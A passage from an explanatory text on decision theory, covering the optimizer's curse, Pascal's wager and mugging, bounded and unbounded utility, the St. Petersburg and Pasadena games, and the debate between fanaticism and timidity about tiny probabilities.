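| Average | 0.3 | 55 | 7.5 |

Multiplying the averages gives $0.3\times 55=16.5$, more than twice the true expected value of 7.5. It would be wrong even if she got every entry in the table right. The difference is the covariance of the chance and the value, which measures how they vary together:

$$E[pV]=E[p]\,E[V]+\operatorname{Cov}(p,V)=16.5-9=7.5.$$

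She should multiply within each case and then average the results. Alternatively, she can use the average value given that she succeeds. Most of her successes would be on easy problems, so that average is $7.5/0.3=25$, not 55.

When the chance and the value rise together, multiplying the averages gives too low a figure. In the flood example, the owner put the chance of a flood at 3.5% if her house was on low ground and 0.5% if it was on high ground, with a loss of £50,000. But water would also be deeper on low ground. If a flood there would cost £80,000, and one on high ground £20,000, the averages are still 2% and £50,000, and their product is £1,000. Her actual expected loss is

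$$\tfrac12\times 0.035\times 80{,}000+\tfrac12\times 0.005\times 20{,}000=1{,}450$$

pounds, so she should be willing to pay nearly half as much again for protection.

### The best-looking estimate

Someone who picks the option with the highest estimate is likely to pick one whose estimate was too high, even if every estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is neither too high nor too low on average. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler called this error the optimizer's curse in 2006.

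Suppose a foundation is choosing between three grants that would each save ten lives. Each estimate is right on average, with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of one life. The highest of the three estimates still averages 10.85 lives, which is 0.85 too high. The excess would be 0.56 with two grants and 1.54 with ten, so the more grants the foundation compares, the more it overestimates the winner on average.

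If these grants are the only options, choosing the winner does no harm, though the results will probably be disappointing. But the foundation might turn down a fourth grant that it knows would save 10.5 lives. It could also choose badly when some estimates are less reliable than others, since the least reliable estimates tend to have the largest errors.

The Bayesian correction is to combine each estimate with what the foundation knew beforehand. Say that the benefits of similar grants are normally distributed around $m$ with a standard deviation of $\tau$, and that an estimate $x$ has an error with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. The expected benefit, given the estimate, is

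$$m+\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}(x-m).$$

The less reliable the estimate is, the further it moves towards the average for similar grants. With $m=10$ and $\tau=1$, two grants might look like this.

| | Estimate | Standard deviation of the error | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| New programme | 16 | 2 | $10+0.2\times 6=11.2$ |
| Well-studied programme | 12 | 0.5 | $10+0.8\times 2=11.6$ |

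The well-studied programme is the better choice, though its first estimate was four lives lower. If the foundation already knew that all grants were equally good, $\tau$ would be 0 and every corrected estimate would be 10.

Choosing the highest corrected estimate doesn't bring the bias back. Among grants with the same evidence as the new programme, the average benefit is 11.2, whether or not a grant ranks first. This depends on the foundation being right about how much grants vary and how large its errors are. It can check by comparing its past estimates with the results, including for grants that didn't look like the best.

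## What follows when a tiny probability is multiplied by an enormous utility?

The foundation that corrected its grant estimates would treat an extravagant claim with suspicion, but some claimed benefits are so large that even a minute chance of them seems to outweigh everything else. The best-known argument of this kind is Pascal's wager. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager*, it is the third of four arguments for believing in God that Blaise Pascal apparently gives in a single section of his *Pensées*. The seminar notes *Pascal's Wager* (2011) present it in a form due to the philosopher Alan Hájek, where $u_1$, $u_2$ and $u_3$ are finite.

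| | God exists | God does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | ∞ | $u_2$ |
| Wager against God | $u_1$ | $u_3$ |

If God exists with any probability $p$ above zero, however small, wagering for God has an expected utility of $p\times\infty+(1-p)u_2=\infty$, while wagering against God has a finite one. The same argument supports tossing a coin to decide whether to wager for God, since that also has infinite expected utility. And if the probability of another god who punishes people infinitely for believing in the first is also above zero, the expected utility of wagering for the first includes $\infty-\infty$, which is undefined.

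### Large stakes and small chances

People often dismiss an argument as "just Pascal's wager" because the stakes are large. In *The Pascal's Wager Fallacy Fallacy*, a post from March 2009, Yudkowsky argued that the wager fails because the Christian God is extremely improbable and equally improbable gods would punish the same choice, not because the payoff is large. One of his examples was cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope that future medicine can revive them. Its supporters say it could add a thousand years to someone's life, but that figure doesn't make cryonics unlikely to work.

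A 5% chance of saving a million people and a 1 in $10^{20}$ chance of saving $5\times10^{24}$ both save 50,000 people in expectation. Someone can distrust the second because its probability is so small and still accept the first. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* points out that even one in a million isn't especially small by everyday standards, since people routinely insure against risks that small.

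Yudkowsky's reply rebuts a bad objection to cryonics, but it doesn't show that cryonics is worth buying. He believed cryonics had a substantial chance of working. A critic might disagree about the probability and put it at one in a billion, or disagree about the utility and think that a thousandth year would add little to a life.

### A mugger with finite promises

Yudkowsky had earlier described a case where the probability really is minute, and he had no satisfactory answer to it. In *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to simulate and kill $3\uparrow\uparrow\uparrow\uparrow3$ people if he doesn't get it. The arrows are a compact way of writing huge numbers. $3\uparrow\uparrow3$ is $3^{27}$, about 7.6 trillion. $3\uparrow\uparrow\uparrow3$ is a tower of exponents, $3^{3^{3^{\cdots}}}$, about 7.6 trillion threes high, and $3\uparrow\uparrow\uparrow\uparrow3$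 is far larger.

The case is a problem for a formal version of Occam's razor, which halves the prior probability of a hypothesis for each extra bit in the shortest computer program that describes it. If another arrow adds ten bits, going from two arrows to three makes the hypothesis about a thousand times less probable, but it increases the number of people from 7.6 trillion to a number with more digits than there are atoms in the known universe. The stakes can therefore grow much faster than the probability falls.

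Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, uses smaller numbers and a promise instead of a threat. His Pascal values every happy day equally, however many he already has, and the money in his wallet is worth one happy day to him. He thinks there is a 1 in $10^{16}$ chance that the mugger has magic powers and will keep any promise he makes. The mugger promises him $10^{18}$ happy days for the wallet. The expected gain in days is

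$$10^{-16}\times 10^{18}-1=99,$$

so Pascal hands it over. All the numbers are finite, so he can't refuse on the ground that infinite utilities are paradoxical.

Pascal might reply that some other being could reward him just as generously for keeping the wallet. But a difference of 1 in $10^{18}$ between the probabilities of the two rewards is worth one expected happy day, so the probabilities would have to be almost equal for the rewards to cancel out. His decision would depend on comparing two probabilities that nobody can estimate that precisely.

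The mugger can make his argument without appealing to magic. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, he asks for a pint in a pub and relies on plausible facts about the long-term future and the minute chance that an everyday action will affect it.

### What "a trillion times better" means

Pascal made himself vulnerable when he described his utilities. *Infinite Prospects* (Russell and Isaacs, 2020) uses gambles to explain what it means for one outcome to be $n$ times as good as another. Relative to staying at home, a trip to the aquarium is $n$ times as good as a trip to the park if a $1/n$ chance of the aquarium, with staying at home otherwise, is exactly as good as the park.

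So when Pascal says that $10^{18}$ happy days are $10^{18}$ times as good as one, he means that he would give up one certain happy day for a 1 in $10^{18}$ chance of them, which already commits him to gambles like the mugger's. If he would refuse all such gambles, then no outcome, not even $10^{18}$ happy days, is $10^{18}$ times as good for him as one happy day.

We can't infer utilities from a count of lives or dollars either. Even if saving each additional person does the same amount of good, saving a trillion lives has a trillion times the utility of saving one only for someone who, like Bankman-Fried, is risk-neutral about how much good they do.

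### When the theorems force a limit

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, in the form we built earlier, covers only lotteries with finitely many outcomes. Pascal ranks these lotteries by their expected number of happy days, which satisfies the theorem's four conditions. The theorem therefore allows his utilities to have no upper limit.

The problem comes with infinitely many outcomes. If utility has no upper limit, we can set the doubling prizes of the St. Petersburg game in utility instead of dollars, starting with 2 for heads on the first toss. Bernoulli's logarithm doesn't solve this version, because the prizes are already measured in utility. If we stop the game after $n$ tosses and give nothing when there have been no heads, its expected utility is $n$. The full game is at least as good as every shortened version, so it is better than any prize it can give.

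If the prize for heads on the first toss is raised from 2 to 3, the improved game must be better than the original, because it gives a larger prize half the time and never a smaller one. But the original is better than any single prize the improved game can give. Savage's last condition, P7, implies that an act that is better than every possible outcome of another act is at least as good as that act. So the original game is at least as good as the improved one, which contradicts the improved game being better.

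Savage requires the agent to rank every act, including these games, so she can satisfy all his conditions only if her utilities have an upper limit. The same argument applied to losses gives a lower limit. Savage acknowledged in a later edition that the decision theorist Peter Fishburn had proved that utility must be bounded above and below.

Russell and Isaacs show that someone without these limits can follow a dominated strategy. Lin values every dollar equally and has a ticket for a St. Petersburg game. Someone across town offers her a ticket for a separate game, plus $100, in exchange for hers. The trip costs only $50, so she goes. When she arrives, she learns that the other ticket has won $16. Her own ticket is worth more to her than $116, or any other finite sum, so she keeps it and goes home $50 poorer. She would have done the same whatever the other ticket had won.

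If Lin thinks ahead, she will stay home. But Russell and Isaacs describe another version of the case, in which thinking ahead leads her to pay $50 to avoid an offer she could have turned down for free. They argue that anyone who accepts independence because of such cases should also accept a form of independence that covers infinitely many outcomes. Someone who answers Allais's critics by being resolute can give the same answer here.

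Strictly speaking, their version rules out any endless series of outcomes in which each is at least twice as good as the last. If preferences are also continuous, utility must be bounded. Without continuity, an agent could still consider one outcome infinitely better than another, like the employee who would refuse any added risk of dismissal, whatever the chance of promotion.

### Leaving some gambles out

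An agent can also keep unbounded utilities by not ranking every gamble. Fishburn (1975), in *Unbounded Expected Utility*, gave conditions that cover some lotteries with infinitely many outcomes, provided they all have finite expected utilities. *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics," and Other Models* similarly extends Savage's theorem. *Utility need not be bounded* also revises Savage's conditions to allow unbounded utilities, and argues that it is pointless to demand an expected utility for every infinite game.

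This makes the case for a limit depend on whether a rational agent has to rank all gambles. Some have no expected utility at all, not even an infinite one. In the Pasadena game, which the philosophers Harris Nover and Alan Hájek introduced in 2004, the prizes alternate between gains and losses. Multiplying each by its probability gives

$$1-\tfrac12+\tfrac13-\tfrac14+\dots$$

In this order the sum is $\log 2$, about 0.69. If we take one gain and then two losses each time, the same terms add up to about 0.35, and other orders can give any total we like. A list of prizes and probabilities doesn't determine which order to use.

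Adding 1 to every prize clearly improves the game, but expected utility theory can't rank the improved game above the original, because neither has an expected utility. The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson has argued that several proposed extensions of the theory also fail to rank gambles when the right ranking seems obvious.

The problem is hard to confine to imaginary games. If an act has any chance of leading to the Pasadena game, its expected utility is undefined too. Peter de Blanc proved in 2007 that, for a certain class of unbounded utility functions, an agent who gives some probability to a wide enough range of hypotheses about how the world works can't assign an expected utility to any act.

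Bounded utilities avoid these problems, but they don't remove every conflict with dominance in Savage's theory. His probabilities only have to add up for finitely many events, so an event with probability 0.5 can consist of infinitely many pieces that each have probability zero. Suppose we raise an act's utility by 1 in the first piece, 1/2 in the second, 1/3 in the third and so on. The act is now better in every state of that event, but its expected utility stays the same, because for any $N$, the first $N$ pieces together have probability zero and the improvement in the rest is below $1/N$. *Savage Without Monotonicity* (2026) studies conflicts of this kind, and *Savage's Axioms Make Dominated Acts Expected Utility Maxima* uses them to question the claim that maximising expected utility protects people from exploitation.

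### Fifty thousand small trades

Even in finite games, it is hard to avoid the mugger's conclusion without being excessively afraid of risk. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine a dying woman with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to trade it for ten years with probability 0.999, then a hundred years with probability $0.999^2$, and so on. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by 0.1%. After 50,000 trades, she will almost certainly die that night.

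Suppose $x$ extra years have a utility of $x/(x+100)$, which can never reach 1.

| Trades accepted | Years promised | Chance of getting them | Expected years | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.0099 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 | 9.99 | 0.0908 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 0.9950 | about 99,500 | 0.9940 |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | 0.9940 | about 994,000 | 0.9939 |
| 50,000 | $10^{50{,}000}$ | below $10^{-21}$ | about $10^{49{,}978}$ | below $10^{-21}$ |

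With this utility function, she accepts five trades and refuses the sixth. She would refuse it even if the devil offered her $10^{50{,}000}$ years, because her utility is already so close to its limit that no number of years could make up for another 0.1% of risk. Beckstead and Thomas call this preference timid. If she instead maximizes the expected number of years, she accepts all the trades, and they call her reckless. She can avoid both only by giving up transitivity, so that each trade is an improvement but the last ticket isn't better than the first.

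In 2022, Wilkinson defended recklessness, which he called fanaticism. He argued that someone who rejects it may have to base her decisions on how many people lived in an ancient civilisation and how happy they were, even though she can't affect them. She might also choose one option before learning about that civilisation, even though she knows she would choose the other whatever she learned.

This is an awkward result, but Lin has the same problem. She knew she would keep her ticket whatever she learned about the other one, and still preferred to trade before she learned it. *On two arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell, 2021) examines Wilkinson's argument and a related one from Beckstead and Thomas.

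Recklessness also leads back to Pascal's wager. A reckless agent will give up any guaranteed benefit for a one in a trillion chance of some much larger finite benefit. An infinite benefit would be better still, so she must also prefer a one in a trillion chance of that. The same is true for any other probability above zero, so if she gives the mugger her wallet, she can't reject the wager just because its reward is infinite.

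Her defenders can say that people's intuitions about large numbers are unreliable. Russell and Isaacs cite an experiment in which people would pay no more to save 20,000 birds than to save 2,000. This is a reason to distrust our first reaction to the devil's last ticket, but it doesn't show that we should accept the ticket.

### The cost of a limit

A limit on utility stops Bostrom's mugger only if the limit is low enough. Let Pascal's wallet have a utility of 1, and let $U$ be the most that any reward could add to his utility. If the mugger has a $10^{-16}$ probability of keeping his promise, the promise is worth at most $10^{-16}U$, so Pascal can refuse if $U$ is below $10^{16}$. If the limit is much higher, the mugger may still be able to make a large enough promise.

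Limiting utility can also lead to strange gambles. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians report that people have always lived well, though there is a remote chance that the records are fake and the past was horrible. Suppose one policy would give everyone alive a small benefit, which would add $10^{-12}$ to the world's utility if the records are genuine, because the world is already so close to the limit. Another policy would benefit only a few people, and only if the records are fake, but it would then add $10^{-6}$. If the chance of a fake is above about one in a million, the second policy has the higher expected utility, though it will almost certainly help nobody.

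This example depends on applying the limit to everything good that has ever happened. A woman deciding how many more years she wants to live can set a limit without thinking about history. The limit is much less plausible when she is deciding how much other people's lives matter, because someone's rescue doesn't seem less important just because many others have lived well.

### Ignoring tiny probabilities

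The philosopher Bradley Monton argued in 2019 that we should treat sufficiently small probabilities as zero, a view that Nicolaus Bernoulli had suggested in a letter of 1714. We could then refuse the mugger whatever he promises. But small probabilities can add up. Suppose we ignore chances below one in a million, and a factory gives each of 100 million people a one in ten million chance of dying. We would ignore each person's risk, although we expect ten people to die.

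We could look at the total number of deaths instead, but then we need a rule for how finely to describe outcomes. If someone tosses a coin 100 times, each sequence has a probability below $10^{-30}$, and we can't ignore them all.

Beckstead and Thomas suggest a better version, which ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best and ignores only the extreme ends, except to break ties. But then a chance of saving $10^{80}$ lives that is slightly below the threshold is no better than a chance of saving one life that is slightly above it. The choice of threshold therefore matters enormously, and there is no obvious place to put it. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* suggests a way to define one, but admits that it is still somewhat arbitrary.

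### Lowering the probability as the promise grows

Pascal could also say that the more the mugger promises, the less likely he is to deliver. If $p(N)$ is the probability that a promise of $N$ happy days comes true, Pascal can refuse every promise as long as

$$N\,p(N)<1.$$

The probability must therefore fall at least as fast as $1/N$.

For promises of money, Pascal has good evidence that the probability of payment falls as the promised sum grows. When Bostrom's mugger offers him 20,000 livres, Pascal doubts that the mugger has that much. Liars can also promise any sum. Suppose 1 stranger in 1,000 is honest, and that 1% of honest strangers but half of the liars would promise 20,000 livres. The chance that the mugger is honest is then about 1 in 50,000, so his promise has an expected value of about 0.4 livres, far less than the 10 in Pascal's wallet.

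The mugger wins only when he claims magic powers and Pascal assigns the same probability to the mugger keeping any promise, however large. Pascal could reasonably think that greater powers are rarer. But he has no evidence that they become rarer fast enough to offset the larger promises, since a being that could do anything could grant $10^{18}$ days as easily as ten.

Another argument applies to Yudkowsky's mugger, who threatens other people. If one person controls the fate of $N$ others, at most one person in $N+1$ can be in that position. Before looking at any other evidence, we should therefore think it very unlikely that our five dollars will decide the fate of all $N$. In 2007 the economist Robin Hanson similarly proposed that harm to many people has little correlation with what a random person claims to be able to bring about. The argument is about evidence, because it would apply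 equally if the stranger offered each of the $N$ people a biscuit. It doesn't clearly apply to Bostrom's mugger, who promises all the happy days to Pascal himself.

Pascal can check his reasoning by changing the stakes, as we did with the flood, and imagining that the mugger promises to add $10^{18}$ grains of sand to a distant desert instead. If he finds that promise more believable only because he wouldn't have to hand over his wallet, he has treated a judgement about utility as a probability.

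This mistake would also stop Pascal from learning. Suppose he lowers the probability to $10^{-100}$ to be safe. To reach even odds, he would need evidence $10^{100}$ times as likely if the mugger is telling the truth as if he isn't. Nothing Pascal could see would be that strong, since he could always be hallucinating. Yudkowsky had a similar worry about penalising hypotheses for the amount of computation they require. Such a penalty would make the galaxies more likely to be lights on a painted backdrop than real.

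If Pascal just doesn't want to give up his wallet for such a small chance, he can express this as a limit on his utility and leave the probability at $10^{-16}$. He will keep his wallet, and he can still change his mind if the mugger starts moving the stars.
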